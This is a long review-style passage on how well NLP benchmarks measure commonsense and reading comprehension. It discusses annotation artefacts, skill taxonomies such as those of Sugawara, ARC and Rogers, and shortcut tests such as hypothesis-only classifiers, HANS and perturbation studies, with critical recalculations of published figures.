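One wrong ending recommends covering a car seat with "vinyl, vinyl, vinyl, or vinyl". The exact rates depend on the checker. Gemma 4 E4B, a smaller model, found language errors in only 12% of the correct endings, half Gemini's rate.

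If most wrong endings are bad in themselves, a model may not need the passage to reject them. Chizhov and colleagues removed the passage and asked models to choose an ending. Ten models chose the ending they gave the highest average log-probability per token, and two of them also answered the items as ordinary multiple-choice questions. On average, 68% of the answers were the same as with the passage. Replacing the passage with "Lorem ipsum", a meaningless filler text, had a similar effect.

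Chizhov and colleagues conclude that the passage plays no decisive role in about 68% of cases. This is slightly overstated, because the passage and the implausibility of the wrong endings can each indicate the same answer. The change in accuracy is easier to interpret. Qwen 2.5 32B scored 84% with the passage and 62% without it, while guessing would score 25%. Without the passage, the model therefore kept (62 − 25) ÷ (84 − 25), or 63%, of its lead over guessing.

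Some of that 63% may still reflect common sense. One wrong ending in the original paper is advice to stop at a red light for no more than two seconds, which anyone who knows about traffic can reject without seeing the passage. But HellaSwag's stated task is to work out what follows from a particular event, which is a different ability.

The same check gives mixed results for other tests. These are the scores of Gemma 3 12B:

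| Benchmark | With the question | Without it | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 79.2% | 64.6% | 25% |
| PIQA | 86.4% | 77.1% | 50% |
| Global PIQA, English part | 84.6% | 79.7% | 50% |
| WinoGrande | 58.9% | 49.8% | 50% |

WinoGrande holds up because its options are single words, which contain no clues to the correct answer. The English part of Global PIQA has only 100 questions, so its drop is too small to interpret.

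Removing bad items doesn't necessarily make a benchmark more useful. Gevers and Daelemans tested 23 models on the four benchmarks, on revised versions of each, and on eight other tasks that depend on unstated knowledge. GoldenSwag, a filtered version of HellaSwag, predicted scores on the other tasks no better than HellaSwag did. The benchmarks' rankings of models agreed most consistently with the rankings on two of the other tasks, one about people's false beliefs and one about the physical plausibility of stories.

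Gevers and Daelemans also tested whether benchmarks best predict performance on tasks of the same type, such as Social IQA for social tasks and PIQA for physical ones. Overall, scores on matching pairs of tests correlated less strongly than scores on mismatched pairs. This is weak evidence against the labels, because some of the eight tasks had as few as 31 items, and small tests give noisy scores, which weaken correlations. But a developer can't assume that the model with the best score on a benchmark labelled "social" will be the best at a social task.

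### A category without a boundary

Content validity depends on defining everything an ability includes, which may be impossible for common sense. Do and colleagues report that Davis calls the boundaries between commonsense and other kinds of knowledge "extremely vague" and thinks trying to make them precise would be wasted effort. Nobody can therefore prove that a list of what common sense includes is complete. For this reason, *WinoWhy* (2020), which sorts the knowledge behind Winograd schemas, includes a type called "Others". The vague boundaries don't undermine Davis's criticism of the benchmarks, because the size of a meson is outside any reasonable boundary.

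People also disagree about what is obvious. Nguyen and colleagues used ratings from 2,046 people on 4,407 statements. Of the 21 people who rated "Eighty percent of success is showing up", 12 agreed with it. Common sense varies between cultures too. Researchers from more than 65 countries wrote everyday questions in their own languages for *Global PIQA* (2025), and about 60% of the questions in the final set depended on local foods, customs or other cultural details.

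A partial list is still useful because it limits the claim to the kinds of knowledge listed. Suppose a developer reports that a system correctly answers 92% of questions about why people do things and how others react, in everyday situations described in English. A company that wants advice on using kitchen tools can see that the test doesn't cover them, even though nobody has listed the rest of common sense. Sugawara and Tsugita recommend dividing understanding into distinguishable abilities partly because this makes it easier to agree on what a result shows.

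Developers can also measure how incomplete a list is for a particular data source. If someone applied LoBue and Yates's types to new entailment problems from the same kinds of text and 10% of the statements fitted none of the types, the list would cover about 90% of the knowledge that such problems need. These methods don't help a developer who wants to claim that a system has common sense without saying which kind.

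### How current models score

The older tests leave little room for improvement. HellaSwag was designed so that people would score about 95% and the models of 2019 less than 50%. According to Chizhov and colleagues' figures, Qwen 2.5 32B scores 92% when it can see all four endings. Faults in the test may prevent scores much above 95%. If 8% of the items have two equally good endings, a perfect reader would get half of those wrong, losing 4 points, and would lose another 1.1 points where the answer key is wrong.

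Nguyen and colleagues avoid a fixed answer key by comparing models with the majority of people. *Consensus* is how often a model agrees with the majority about a statement, and *awareness* is how often it correctly predicts what most people think. They combine the two into a score they call commonsensicality:

commonsensicality = √(consensus × awareness)

A model with 75% consensus and 85% awareness would score 80%. Of 35 models, 25 scored below the human median. The best, Mixtral-8x22B, scored 82.3% and beat 64.5% of the participants. A low score doesn't always mean a model lacks knowledge. Claude 3 Opus disagreed with the statement about showing up, which lowered its consensus score, but correctly predicted that most people would agree. Many of the models are several generations old, so the results are weak evidence of how the best models of late 2026 compare with people.

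Gemini 3 Pro ranks first on the LLM Stats leaderboard for Global PIQA with an average of 93.4%, though newer models may do better. Accuracy can still vary widely between languages. One part of the benchmark has 103 four-option questions, written to avoid cultural references and translated into 131 language varieties. On this part, the best commercial model in the paper had a gap of 68 percentage points between its best and worst languages. Its accuracy in the worst language was therefore at most 32%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Since the model could answer the same questions in other languages, it probably had the everyday knowledge but couldn't read the language well enough to use it.

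## Classifying the skills that reading comprehension and question answering require

A reader has to combine knowledge of language with knowledge of the everyday world to answer a question about a passage. MCTest, a 2013 benchmark, consists of short stories that crowdworkers wrote for children. In one of them, Sara wants to play on a baseball team but has never tried to hit a ball. Her father gives her a bat, and they go to the park to practise. The question is why Sara was practising, and the answer is that she wanted to play on a team.

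Developers could correctly describe the same test item as requiring a reader to understand a motive, connect two sentences, or work out who "they" refers to. If developers choose different labels, their published skill profiles can't be compared. Researchers have proposed several standard lists of skills to prevent this.

### Hard questions about easy texts

*Evaluation Metrics for Machine Reading Comprehension* (Sugawara, Kido and colleagues, 2017) lists 13 *prerequisite skills* that a reader may need. The list expands an earlier one of ten, drawing on psychological research on reading and on work on textual entailment, including LoBue and Yates's. Four annotators looked at each question with its passage and answer, picked out the sentences needed to answer it, and marked every skill required. They labelled 100 questions from each of six datasets. The table gives the share of questions that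 needed each skill in MCTest, SQuAD and QA4MRE (expert-written questions about technical documents).

| Skill | MCTest | SQuAD | QA4MRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking several objects or people | 6% | 3% | 11% |
| Mathematical reasoning | 4% | 0% | 4% |
| Coreference | 49% | 13% | 32% |
| Logical reasoning (conditions, quantifiers, negation) | 2% | 0% | 15% |
| Analogy, including metaphor | 0% | 0% | 7% |
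| Causal relations marked by words such as "because" | 6% | 0% | 1% |
| Relations in space and time | 9% | 2% | 26% |
| Ellipsis | 4% | 3% | 13% |
| Bridging (inference from knowledge of words and grammar) | 26% | 42% | 69% |
| Elaboration (inference from general knowledge) | 8% | 13% | 60% |
| Knowledge about the writer, reader or type of text | 1% | 0% | 1% |
| Relations between clauses in complex sentences | 40% | 28% | 52% |
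| Punctuation | 1% | 24% | 34% |

For the question about Sara, Sugawara and colleagues mention causal relations, coreference ("they" are Sara and her father) and ellipsis ("team" means "baseball team").

The annotators agreed 90.1% of the time on a sample of 62 questions. This figure overstates their reliability, because most questions don't need most of the skills, and annotators will often agree by chance that a skill is absent. If the figure counts all 13 yes-or-no decisions per question, annotators who assigned skills at random, at the rates found across the six datasets, would agree about 79% of the time, and 90.1% agreement would correspond to a kappa of about 0.5.

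Sugawara and colleagues separately measured how hard the texts are to read, using features such as word and sentence length. They also calculated the Flesch–Kincaid grade level, which estimates how many years of education a reader needs. In their published skill averages, nonsensical or unanswerable questions count as needing no skills, so the last column below excludes those questions.

| Dataset | Source of the text | Grade level | Skills per question | Skills per answerable question |
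|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who-did-What | News | 15.3 | 2.43 | 3.3 |
| QA4MRE | Technical documents | 15.0 | 3.25 | 3.6 |
| SQuAD | Wikipedia | 14.7 | 1.28 | 1.3 |
| NewsQA | News | 12.6 | 1.99 | 2.0 |
| MS MARCO | Web pages | 12.1 | 1.19 | 1.4 |
| MCTest | Children's stories | 3.6 | 1.56 | 1.6 |

Across all the questions, the number of skills a question required was only weakly related to readability, with correlations from 0.025 to 0.416. The strongest correlation, with sentence length, accounts for only about 17% of the variation. Sugawara and colleagues conclude that a dataset can be easy to read but difficult to answer, and give MCTest as an example.

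MCTest is a weak example, though, because it ranks fourth of the six datasets by number of skills required, and its small lead over SQuAD could be due to chance. "Difficult" here means only that a question needs many skills. An earlier study found that such questions are harder, but nobody checked this on the new sample by having people or systems answer the questions. The comparison between SQuAD and QA4MRE is more convincing, because their texts are about equally hard to read, yet QA4MRE's questions need more than twice as many skills. A developer therefore can't make a reading test demanding just by choosing texts that are hard to read.

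### When annotators disagree about reasoning

*A Survey on Machine Reading Comprehension* (2020) calls the definitions of such skills "often subjective and changeable". This proved to be a practical problem in an attempt to label school science questions.

The questions come from ARC, a multiple-choice benchmark built from standardised school tests. Its harder part, the Challenge Set, contains questions that two simple programs got wrong. *Think you have Solved Question Answering?* (2018), which introduced ARC, gave examples of the knowledge and reasoning involved but did not define the categories. Boratko, Padigela and colleagues (2018), in *A Systematic Classification of Knowledge, Reasoning, and Context within the ARC Dataset*, supplied definitions for two separate lists:

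- **Knowledge:** definitions, basic facts, causes and processes, purposes, algebra, experiments, and models of the physical world.
- **Reasoning:** matching the wording of the question to a known fact, explanation from one fact, "multihop" reasoning from two or more facts, hypothetical cases, comparison, algebra, physical models, analogy, and "question logic", for questions that make no sense without the answer options.

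Ten annotators labelled 192 questions, with at least three annotators per question. They could choose several labels in order of importance, but the agreement figures use only the first. For knowledge labels, Fleiss's kappa was 0.342, and a question's annotators all chose the same first label in 64 cases. For reasoning labels, they did so in only 27.

Boratko and colleagues report a kappa of −0.683 for reasoning and conclude that the annotators agreed no better than chance. The figure must be a mistake, because with three annotators kappa can't fall below −0.5 even if they disagree about every question. Recalculating kappa from the counts in the paper gives about 0.2, and the same calculation for knowledge reproduces the published 0.342. Agreement on reasoning was therefore better than chance, but too weak to support a separate score for each reasoning type.

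One ARC question asks how giant redwood trees change energy. A student who finds a sentence saying that trees turn solar energy into chemical energy only has to match the words. Another student might find that plants do this and then need a second fact, that trees are plants. The type of reasoning depends on what the student already knows or can look up, so the question alone doesn't determine it. To reduce this problem, Boratko and colleagues told annotators to imagine a competent student with access to Wikipedia. The annotators still disagreed about when a question needed multihop reasoning. At least one of them put "multihop" first for 45 questions, but they never all did so for the same question.

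Finding the right facts also mattered a great deal for systems. A reading program answered 7 of 47 questions correctly with sentences from an automatic search, and 27 with sentences that the annotators had selected. A developer who saw only the first result might have blamed the program's reasoning when the search had failed.

### Comparing six datasets

*A Framework for Evaluation of Machine Reading Comprehension Gold Standards* (Schlegel, Valentino et al., 2020) provides one set of labels for comparing many reading datasets. The labels cover the form of the answer, whether the answer key is correct, and the reasoning, background knowledge and linguistic features involved. The linguistic categories come from GLUE's diagnostic set, and the reasoning categories are based on research into science questions.

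The first author labelled 50 random items from each of six datasets, and the second author also labelled a fifth of them. Scoring one author's labels against the other's gave an F1 of 0.82, ranging from 0.73 on ReCoRD to 0.88 on HotpotQA. This means both authors assigned about 70% of the labels that either one assigned. Like the 90.1% above, this figure is not corrected for chance agreement.

The kinds of reasoning required mostly matched what each dataset's designers had asked for. HotpotQA items combine facts from several articles, and 80% of those sampled required operations such as linking two passages or comparing two things. DROP was designed to test arithmetic, and 68% of its sampled items required it. Only MultiRC had sampled items that required reasoning about causes (32%).

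Schlegel and colleagues also looked for words that change the meaning of a sentence while leaving most of it the same. In one example, a football player scores a touchdown from 42 yards and "almost" scores another from 50. A system that ignores "almost" will give the wrong answer when asked for the longest touchdown. None of the 300 sampled items depended on a word of this kind or on an "if". Negation mattered in 2% to 4% of the items in three datasets and in none from the others. Such questions may still exist, since finding none in 50 random items is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6% in that dataset. But a high score on these datasets is weak evidence that a system takes such words into account.

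The first author also judged the answer key debatable for 34% of MS MARCO items and 32% of NewsQA items. For a question about where a person was killed, the key is "Arkansas", although the passage also names the county. A system that gave the more precise answer would be marked wrong, and a skill profile would record this as a reading failure.

### Separating format from skill

*QA Dataset Explosion* (Rogers, Gardner and Augenstein, 2021), a survey of more than 200 datasets, argues that a dataset's format is not a kind of reasoning. Researchers often write about extractive question answering, the format of SQuAD, as if it were one kind of problem. The survey first classifies a dataset by the form of its questions, answers and evidence. A question can be a full sentence, a search query, a sentence with a gap or an unfinished story. The answer can be copied from the text, chosen from a list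 of options, picked from fixed categories such as yes and no, or written freely.

They also separate *information-seeking* questions, asked by people who wanted to know the answer, from *probing* questions, asked by people who already knew it. People seldom ask a search engine complicated questions because they don't expect it to handle them. A benchmark of real searches may therefore be realistic but require little complex reasoning.

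For skills, Rogers and colleagues propose five dimensions:

- **Inference:** how strongly the evidence supports the answer, from strict deduction to a good guess.
- **Retrieval:** whether there is an answer at all, and where to look for it.
- **Input:** understanding the words, grammar and numbers, and carrying out operations on them such as addition.
- **World modelling:** keeping track of places, times, causes, and what each character believes.
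- **Multi-step reasoning:** combining several pieces of information or several of the skills above.

Annotators describe every question on each dimension, so they don't have to decide whether it is mainly "causal" or mainly "multihop". The scheme also reveals a shortage of datasets for deductive reasoning. Rogers and colleagues knew of only one devoted to it, LogiQA, which uses questions from civil service exams.

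The survey classifies whole datasets, so it doesn't report how well annotators agree on individual questions. Agreement may well be low, because in an earlier study that Rogers and colleagues cite, neither experts nor crowdworkers did particularly well at labelling what information a question requires. Rogers and colleagues expect the inference dimension to need the most specialist knowledge.

### Starting from what a reader should know

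All the schemes so far label questions that somebody has already written. Dunietz, Burnham and colleagues (2020), in *To Test Machine Comprehension, Start by Defining Comprehension*, begin instead with what a system should know after reading a text. They chose short stories because many applications depend on accounts of events, such as a program that helps people decide whether they have grounds for a lawsuit. Psychologists have also studied what people pay attention to when they read stories. From this research Dunietz and colleagues derive a "template of understanding" with four groups of questions:

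- **Space:** Where are the people and things throughout the story, and where do events happen?
- **Time:** What happens, in what order, and how long does each state last?
- **Causes:** How do events and states physically bring about others?
- **Motives:** How do characters' beliefs, desires and emotions lead to their actions?

An annotator answers these questions in plain English for each story. In one story, a dog called Rover runs outside, feels the rain and runs back in. "Why did Rover run inside?" could have many answers, so the annotator explains why he ran inside rather than staying outside. The annotator writes that if Rover goes in, he will be inside, that it is raining, and that things inside don't get rained on. Rover would rather stay dry, because most dogs would. The explanation continues until each step rests on a fact from the story or on general knowledge. The record also contains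 facts that hardly anyone would think to ask about, such as that it is still raining at the end.

Five annotators tried successive versions of the guidelines on 12 stories. Dunietz and colleagues describe the results but give no agreement figure. Annotators made similar claims about causes and motives but divided the explanations into steps differently. They agreed more about space when they sketched each scene first.

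To test XLNet, an existing system, the researchers wrote 201 multiple-choice questions about two stories from RACE, a benchmark based on English learning materials for Chinese school students. XLNet had scored 81.75% on RACE itself. The new questions formed 98 groups, and the questions within each group asked for the same information in different words. Two colleagues with non-technical degrees provided the human scores.

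| Questions | XLNet | People | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space and time | 33% | 93% | 20% |
| Causes and motives | 38% | 97% | 13% |
| All questions | 37% | 96% | 15% |
| Groups with every version answered correctly | 20% | 93% | 4% |

Dunietz and colleagues take this as strong evidence that existing systems could not understand stories, as they define understanding. XLNet clearly had no reliable grasp of these two stories. But the researchers also deliberately wrote wrong answers that reused words from the passage, and they gave an average of 5.1 options per question. These differences from RACE may partly explain XLNet's low score. Conventional questions about the same stories, with equally tempting wrong answers, would have shown whether XLNet failed because of what the questions asked or because of the answer options. The experiment is also weak evidence about other systems, and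 no evidence about the models of late 2026.

### One question under five schemes

The question about Sara can be classified under all five schemes, though with some difficulty. The first row uses the labels that Sugawara and colleagues mention. The other labels are based on each scheme's published definitions, and another annotator might choose differently.

| Scheme | Labels for "Why was Sara practising?" |
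|---|---|
| Prerequisite skills | Causal relation; coreference; ellipsis |
| ARC types | Knowledge: causes, though the fit is poor. Reasoning: explanation or multihop |
| Framework for six datasets | Answer: paraphrase of the text. Reasoning: causal, linking two sentences. Knowledge: intuitive. Language: coreference |
| Five dimensions | Inference: best explanation, not deduction. Retrieval: the passage plus common knowledge. Input: coreference, ellipsis. World: causes. Several steps |
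| Story template | Motive |

Every scheme can record the connection between Sara's wish and her practice, but only the story template distinguishes motives from physical causes. Under the other schemes, this item would count towards the same score as a question about why a window broke when a ball hit it. A system that handles physical causes well but motives poorly would get a middling score for "causes", and a reader couldn't tell why.

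The schemes also differ in how they treat unstated knowledge. Readers are never told that Sara practised to get onto the team. They have to assume that practice makes people better players and that better players are more likely to get onto teams. Annotators using the story template have to write these assumptions down. With the ARC types, annotators who count the assumptions as facts will choose "multihop", while those who find them too obvious to mention will choose "explanation". This may be one reason the ARC annotators disagreed so often.

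Labels for a single item also can't show which questions are missing. The template requires a question about where Sara is at the end of the story and another about whether she got the bat before or after she went to the park. A list of the skills needed to explain her practice wouldn't show that nobody had asked these two questions.

### Lists from questions and lists from theory

LoBue and Yates derived their types of commonsense knowledge *bottom-up*, from existing benchmark items, while ATOMIC's relations are *top-down*, based on a view of what people infer. Lists of reading skills differ in the same way, and a purely bottom-up list can't show what a benchmark leaves out.

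In practice, most of the schemes are mixtures. Schlegel and colleagues found that no sampled item depended on "if", and Sugawara and colleagues reported 0% for causal relations in SQuAD. Both could find these gaps because they had taken the categories from elsewhere. An annotator who labels existing questions can therefore notice that a skill is missing only if somebody has already defined a category for it.

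Dunietz and colleagues give a reason to expect further gaps. People tend to skip questions whose answers seem obvious to them, whether they are writing questions for a test or asking because they need an answer. Tenants who call the housing charity ask about deposits and repairs, but not whether "the Tenant" in clause 9 is the same person as "the Tenant" in clause 2. A system that confuses the two could still do well on the charity's benchmark and then tell a subtenant that the landlord owes her money. To avoid this, the charity could list what an adviser has to know about any agreement, such as who owes what to whom, by when and with what exceptions, and then write questions for whatever the tenants left out.

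A top-down list is only as complete as the theory behind it. The story template doesn't cover a story's message, as its designers acknowledge. *NarraBench* (Hamilton, Wilkens and Piper, 2025) starts from literary theory instead and lists 50 narrative tasks. They include style, point of view and "revelation" (how a story creates suspense, curiosity and surprise), none of which is in the template. Which list is better depends on the application, since a program that comments on manuscripts needs to understand suspense and a legal aid program probably doesn't.

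Hamilton and colleagues compared their tasks with 78 existing benchmarks and estimated that only 27% of the tasks were well covered. Events, style, perspective and revelation were almost absent. This list of missing topics is more useful than the exact percentage, which deserves little weight because half of the benchmarks had no available data and because it counts naming a character as much as judging an author's intentions. The topics may be missing because many of the tasks have no single correct answer. Readers can reasonably disagree about whether a scene is surprising, for example, and a benchmark with a fixed answer key can't accommodate that.

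In *From Isolated Tasks to Structured Capabilities* (July 2026), Fang, Wo and colleagues used research on human cognition to define a much broader top-down scheme of 14 areas of ability with 91 subskills. They then used language models to identify which areas each of 15,934 conference papers from 2023 to 2025 studied directly. Word and text meaning appeared in 22.3% of the papers and reasoning in 21.3%, while six areas each appeared in fewer than 2%. Because these percentages are based on papers rather than test items, they show which areas researchers have neglected but not what a particular benchmark leaves out.

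### Schemes for current models

Newer models have made it important to test whether a model answers from the passage rather than from what it already knows. A model that has learned that Paris is the capital of France may answer "Paris" even when a story says the capital has moved to Lyon. *MRCEval* (Ma, Peng and colleagues, 2025) includes this skill among the 13 it tests with 2,103 multiple-choice questions. Its three main groups of skills are understanding the passage, using outside knowledge, and reasoning.

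The profiles show differences that an average would hide. DeepSeek-V3 scored 84.0% on questions that require combining several facts but only 9.0% on passages that contradict common knowledge. Mistral 7B, a much weaker model overall, scored 22.5% on the first type and 52.0% on the second. Ma and colleagues suggest that larger models memorize more facts and rely on them too much. This result matters to a company that wants answers from its own documents, because those documents may be more recent than the model's training data.

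Ma and colleagues built the benchmark from 11 existing datasets and generally gave every item from a dataset, or from one part of it, the same label. All the SQuAD questions count as "entity facts", for example, although many also require bridging or untangling a complex sentence. The researchers also kept only questions that at least one of three small models had answered incorrectly, which lowers the scores by different amounts for different skills. The profiles are therefore safer for comparing models on the same skill than for comparing one skill with another, as with GLUE's diagnostic set.

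Other researchers have replaced yes-or-no labels with levels. The question about Sara and a question about three nested exceptions in a contract both require reasoning, but in very different amounts. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) defines 18 scales, each from 0 to 5 or above, with a description and three examples for every level. A language model rates the items, because hiring people to rate every new benchmark on every scale would cost too much. *Scales++* (2025) uses GPT-4o to rate items on 16 such scales, including verbal comprehension, logical reasoning and identifying relevant information.

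*KLEAR* (November 2026) applies a similar method to 7,340 questions from Korean benchmarks. GPT-5.4 rates each question on two four-level scales, one for the knowledge the question requires and one for how much work it takes to apply that knowledge to the case. The scales resemble ARC's separation of knowledge and reasoning and may have the same weakness, because GPT-5.4 bases its application rating on a worked solution supplied with the question. The redwood question could get a lower application rating if its solution starts from "trees turn solar energy into chemical energy" than if it starts from plants in general.

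The researchers also set GPT-5.4 to give the most predictable output, so it should produce nearly the same labels if they run it again. When three people label the same questions, they will disagree about some, and their disagreements show which categories need better definitions. A single model can apply a vague definition consistently, which hides the problem, so developers who use one still need several people to label a sample of the questions.

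## Whether items test the skills they are labelled with

Annotators often disagree about which reading skills a question requires. Even a label that everyone accepts only describes how a person would answer the item, and a system may answer it another way. Suppose text 1 of an inference item is "A man is playing a guitar on the beach" and text 2 is "Nobody is playing an instrument." A person has to know that a guitar is an instrument to see that the texts contradict each other. A system that has learned the shortcut that "nobody" usually signals a contradiction will also get the item right, and it would give the same answer if text 1 were blank.

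Three experiments from 2018 and 2019 introduced different ways of looking for shortcuts. The systems they tested are long out of date, so the methods now matter more than the scores.

### Hiding half of the item

For the inference benchmarks SNLI and MultiNLI (the source of GLUE's MNLI task), crowdworkers read text 1 and wrote three versions of text 2: one that had to be true, one that might be true and one that had to be false. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) describes a simple classifier trained to guess the label from text 2 alone, using little more than single words and pairs of neighbouring words.

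| Test set | Classifier that sees only text 2 | Always choosing the most common label |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 67.0% | 34.3% |
| MultiNLI, same kinds of text as in training | 53.9% | 35.4% |
| MultiNLI, other kinds of text | 52.3% | 35.2% |

The clues probably came from habits that helped the crowdworkers write quickly. They often made a sentence false by adding a negation or saying that somebody was sleeping. They made sentences true by replacing "dog" with "animal" or "guitar" with "instrument". They added a reason or purpose to sentences that might be true, which made those sentences longer. The SNLI instructions may have encouraged these habits, because their example turned two dogs running through a field into "animals outdoors" for the true sentence and added "to catch a stick" for the uncertain one.

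Gururangan and colleagues then called the items that the classifier got right "easy" and the rest "hard". DIIN, the best of three full systems, scored 93.4% on the easy SNLI items and 72.7% on the hard ones. The researchers concluded that such systems succeed mostly because of the easy items and rely heavily on the clues.

The first half of this conclusion is less damaging than it sounds, because easy items make up 67% of the test and so would supply most of any good system's correct answers. DIIN scored 93.4% on easy items and 86.5% overall, so easy items supplied 72% of its correct answers (0.67 × 93.4 ÷ 86.5). A system that used only the classifier's clues would get hardly any hard items right, so DIIN must have used text 1 for many of them. The experiment does mean that a developer who reports 80% on SNLI should compare it with the 67% that is possible without reading text 1, rather than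 the 34% from always giving the same label.

Deleting the easy items wouldn't solve the problem, since they are correct and a system should know, for example, that a dog is an animal. Deletion can also create new clues. If developers removed every contradiction containing "no", the word would signal that an item is not a contradiction. Gururangan and colleagues suggest balancing such words across the labels instead.

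Items written by language models also contain clues to their labels. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports that classifiers that see only text 2 do well on items written by three language models. Classifiers trained on one model's items did much better on the other models' items than on SNLI, so the models may write in similar ways. Developers who replace crowdworkers with a language model therefore still need to run this test, which takes little compute. The experiment that removed HellaSwag's passages showed that other benchmarks need it too.

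### Writing items on which the shortcut fails

Hiding text 1 can't reveal a shortcut that uses both texts. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that systems were labelling text 2 as entailed whenever all its words appeared in text 1. They tested this with HANS, a set of 30,000 items built from templates. The shortcut gives the right answer for half of the items and the wrong one for the rest.

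The table shows three versions of the shortcut, each narrower than the one before, and the accuracy of a BERT model trained on MNLI.

| Text 1 supposedly entails | Item on which this fails | BERT where the shortcut works | BERT where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any sentence made from its words | "The doctor was paid by the actor" doesn't entail "The doctor paid the actor" | 95% | 16% |
| Any unbroken stretch of its words | "The doctor near the actor danced" doesn't entail "The actor danced" | 99% | 4% |
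| Any complete clause in it | "If the artist slept, the actor ran" doesn't entail "The artist slept" | 98% | 16% |

BERT scored 84% on MNLI itself. Its six separate HANS scores show that it answered "entailed" almost every time, although their average of 55% looks like guessing between two labels. Three other systems scored between 1% and 11% on items where the shortcuts fail.

People found HANS harder than MNLI but didn't make the same mistakes as models did. Crowdworkers scored 75% on the entailed items and 77% on the non-entailed items, and three linguists averaged 97% overall.

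HANS is strong evidence about how these systems treated pairs of sentences with the same words, but it doesn't explain their MNLI scores, because such pairs are rare in MNLI. McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 training examples that support the broadest version of the shortcut and 261 that contradict it, together 0.6% of the training data. Systems may also have relied on a looser version, such as predicting entailment when the sentences share many words, but HANS doesn't measure how often they did.

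HANS also doesn't show that BERT couldn't tell who paid whom, because BERT's original failure was at least partly due to what MNLI had taught it. After the researchers added 30,000 similar items to its training data, its scores on all six parts rose to about 100%, while its MNLI score barely changed. Some of this improvement may have come from learning the templates. When the researchers left certain templates out of the extra training, BERT's score on one type with relative clauses still rose from 18% to 84%. But it scored 0% on passive sentences that do entail text 2, probably because the extra training included only passives that don't.

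### Removing the information a skill needs

HANS requires researchers to guess the shortcut first. Sugawara, Inui and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Benchmarking Capacity of Machine Reading Comprehension Datasets*, instead started with 12 reading skills and, for each one, removed information that a reader would need to use that skill. To test whether questions require causal reasoning, for example, they deleted words such as "because" from the passage.

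Let *x* be an item, *y* its correct answer, *f* a system and σ the change that removes the information. The rule is:

if *f*(*x*) = *y* and *f*(σ(*x*)) = *y*, then *x* can be solved without the skill.

They applied the changes to ten datasets and tested a large version of BERT trained on unchanged passages. The last column gives the share of its original score that the model kept, averaged over the ten datasets.

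| Skill | What they changed in the passage | SQuAD (F1) | RACE (accuracy) | Share of score kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 91.5 | 68.8 | 100% |
| Using function words | Deleted words such as "the", "of" and "not" | 80.7 | 62.0 | 89.2% |
| Sentence structure | Shuffled the words within each sentence | 62.1 | 59.7 | 78.5% |
| Relations between sentences | Shuffled the sentences | 90.3 | 66.8 | 95.4% |
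| Logical reasoning | Deleted words such as "not", "every" and "if" | 91.0 | 67.7 | 98.7% |
| Pronouns | Deleted personal and possessive pronouns | 91.2 | 68.3 | 99.1% |
| Causal reasoning | Deleted words such as "because" | 91.2 | 68.2 | 99.6% |

Sugawara and colleagues conclude that most of the questions BERT answered correctly don't necessarily require grammar or complex reasoning. For multiple-choice tests, the shares in the last column exaggerate this a little, because a system can still get some answers right by guessing. When the words were shuffled, BERT kept 87% of its RACE score but only 79% of its lead over guessing.

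When a system's score stays high after words are removed from the items, we learn something about the items but much less about the system. Suppose a tourist orders the right dish from a French menu with photographs, and does so again after someone covers the words. Ordering from this menu evidently doesn't test French, but the tourist may still speak it and may have read the words the first time. Similarly, BERT may have used the meaning of "because" in the original passages and other clues when the word was missing.

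A reader may also be able to restore the deleted words, and would then still be using grammar. Most English speakers, for example, can fill the gap in "she depends ___ her brother". In a check of 40 questions that BERT had answered correctly, annotators could guess the deleted function words in 55% of those from SQuAD and 15% of those from RACE, but never needed them to find the answer.

A drop in score is also hard to interpret, since a system may do worse on shuffled text just because it has never seen any. When the researchers trained BERT on shuffled sentences, it kept an average of 91.8% of its original score, compared with 78.5% without that training. More than half of the original drop therefore came from unfamiliarity, and only the rest could be due to lost information. Even a drop that remains after such training shows only that this system couldn't answer without the skill, since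 another system might be able to.

### Disabling part of a model

These experiments change the items, whereas Kim, Shim and colleagues (2025) changed the model in *Benchmark Profiling* to find out which of ten abilities each of ten popular benchmarks depends on. The abilities include deduction, recall of facts and reasoning about time.

Their method starts with 2,000 multiple-choice questions for each ability, written by the language model o4-mini. From a model's performance on these questions, the researchers estimate how much each of its parameters matters for the ability. They set the most important 1.024% to zero, considering only the parameters outside the model's attention mechanism, and run the damaged model on the benchmarks. The result is an *ability impact score*:

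impact = (original score − score after damage) ÷ (original score − score from guessing)

An impact of 0.10 means that the model lost a tenth of its lead over guessing.

The profiles for Llama 3.1 8B often don't match the benchmarks' labels. On GSM8K, a benchmark of mathematical word problems, disabling the parameters for quantitative reasoning had an impact of 0.060. Disabling those for any of five other abilities had a larger impact, the largest being 0.091 for recall of facts. On LogiQA, a deduction benchmark based on civil service exams, the impact was 0.019 for deduction and 0.033 each for reasoning about time and reasoning about everyday causes.

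These differences are too small to justify relabelling a benchmark. LogiQA has four options per question, so the gap between 0.033 and 0.019 is at most about one percentage point of accuracy. Outside the two programming benchmarks, no ability had an impact as high as 0.10. The method also found that arithmetic matters less than factual recall in a test of arithmetic problems, which is hard to believe. More likely, it didn't isolate the parameters for arithmetic. The same language model generated all ten question sets in the same four-option format, so some of the selected parameters may just help with questions of that kind. Setting an equal number of random parameters to zero would show how much of each drop comes from general damage to the model.

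The published numbers are also inconsistent. After the researchers disabled the parameters for recalling details from a passage, accuracy on Natural Questions fell from 17.9% to 12.0%. That implies an impact of 0.33, but the profile lists 0.09.

Kim and colleagues had ten volunteers match a sample of the questions to a list of ten abilities. The volunteers, who also saw the answers, chose the intended ability for 92.2% of the sample. This confirms that the questions seem to people to test the intended abilities, but the original problem remains, because people's view of what a question requires may not describe how a model answers it.

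The researchers also compared the profiles of three models. The average similarity was 0.64 on a scale from 0 to 1, which they read as broad agreement because it is above 0.5. But a profile that depends entirely on one ability and a profile split equally between that ability and another would score 0.69. An average of 0.64 is therefore weak evidence that a profile reflects the benchmark rather than the particular model.

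### Rating the demands of each item

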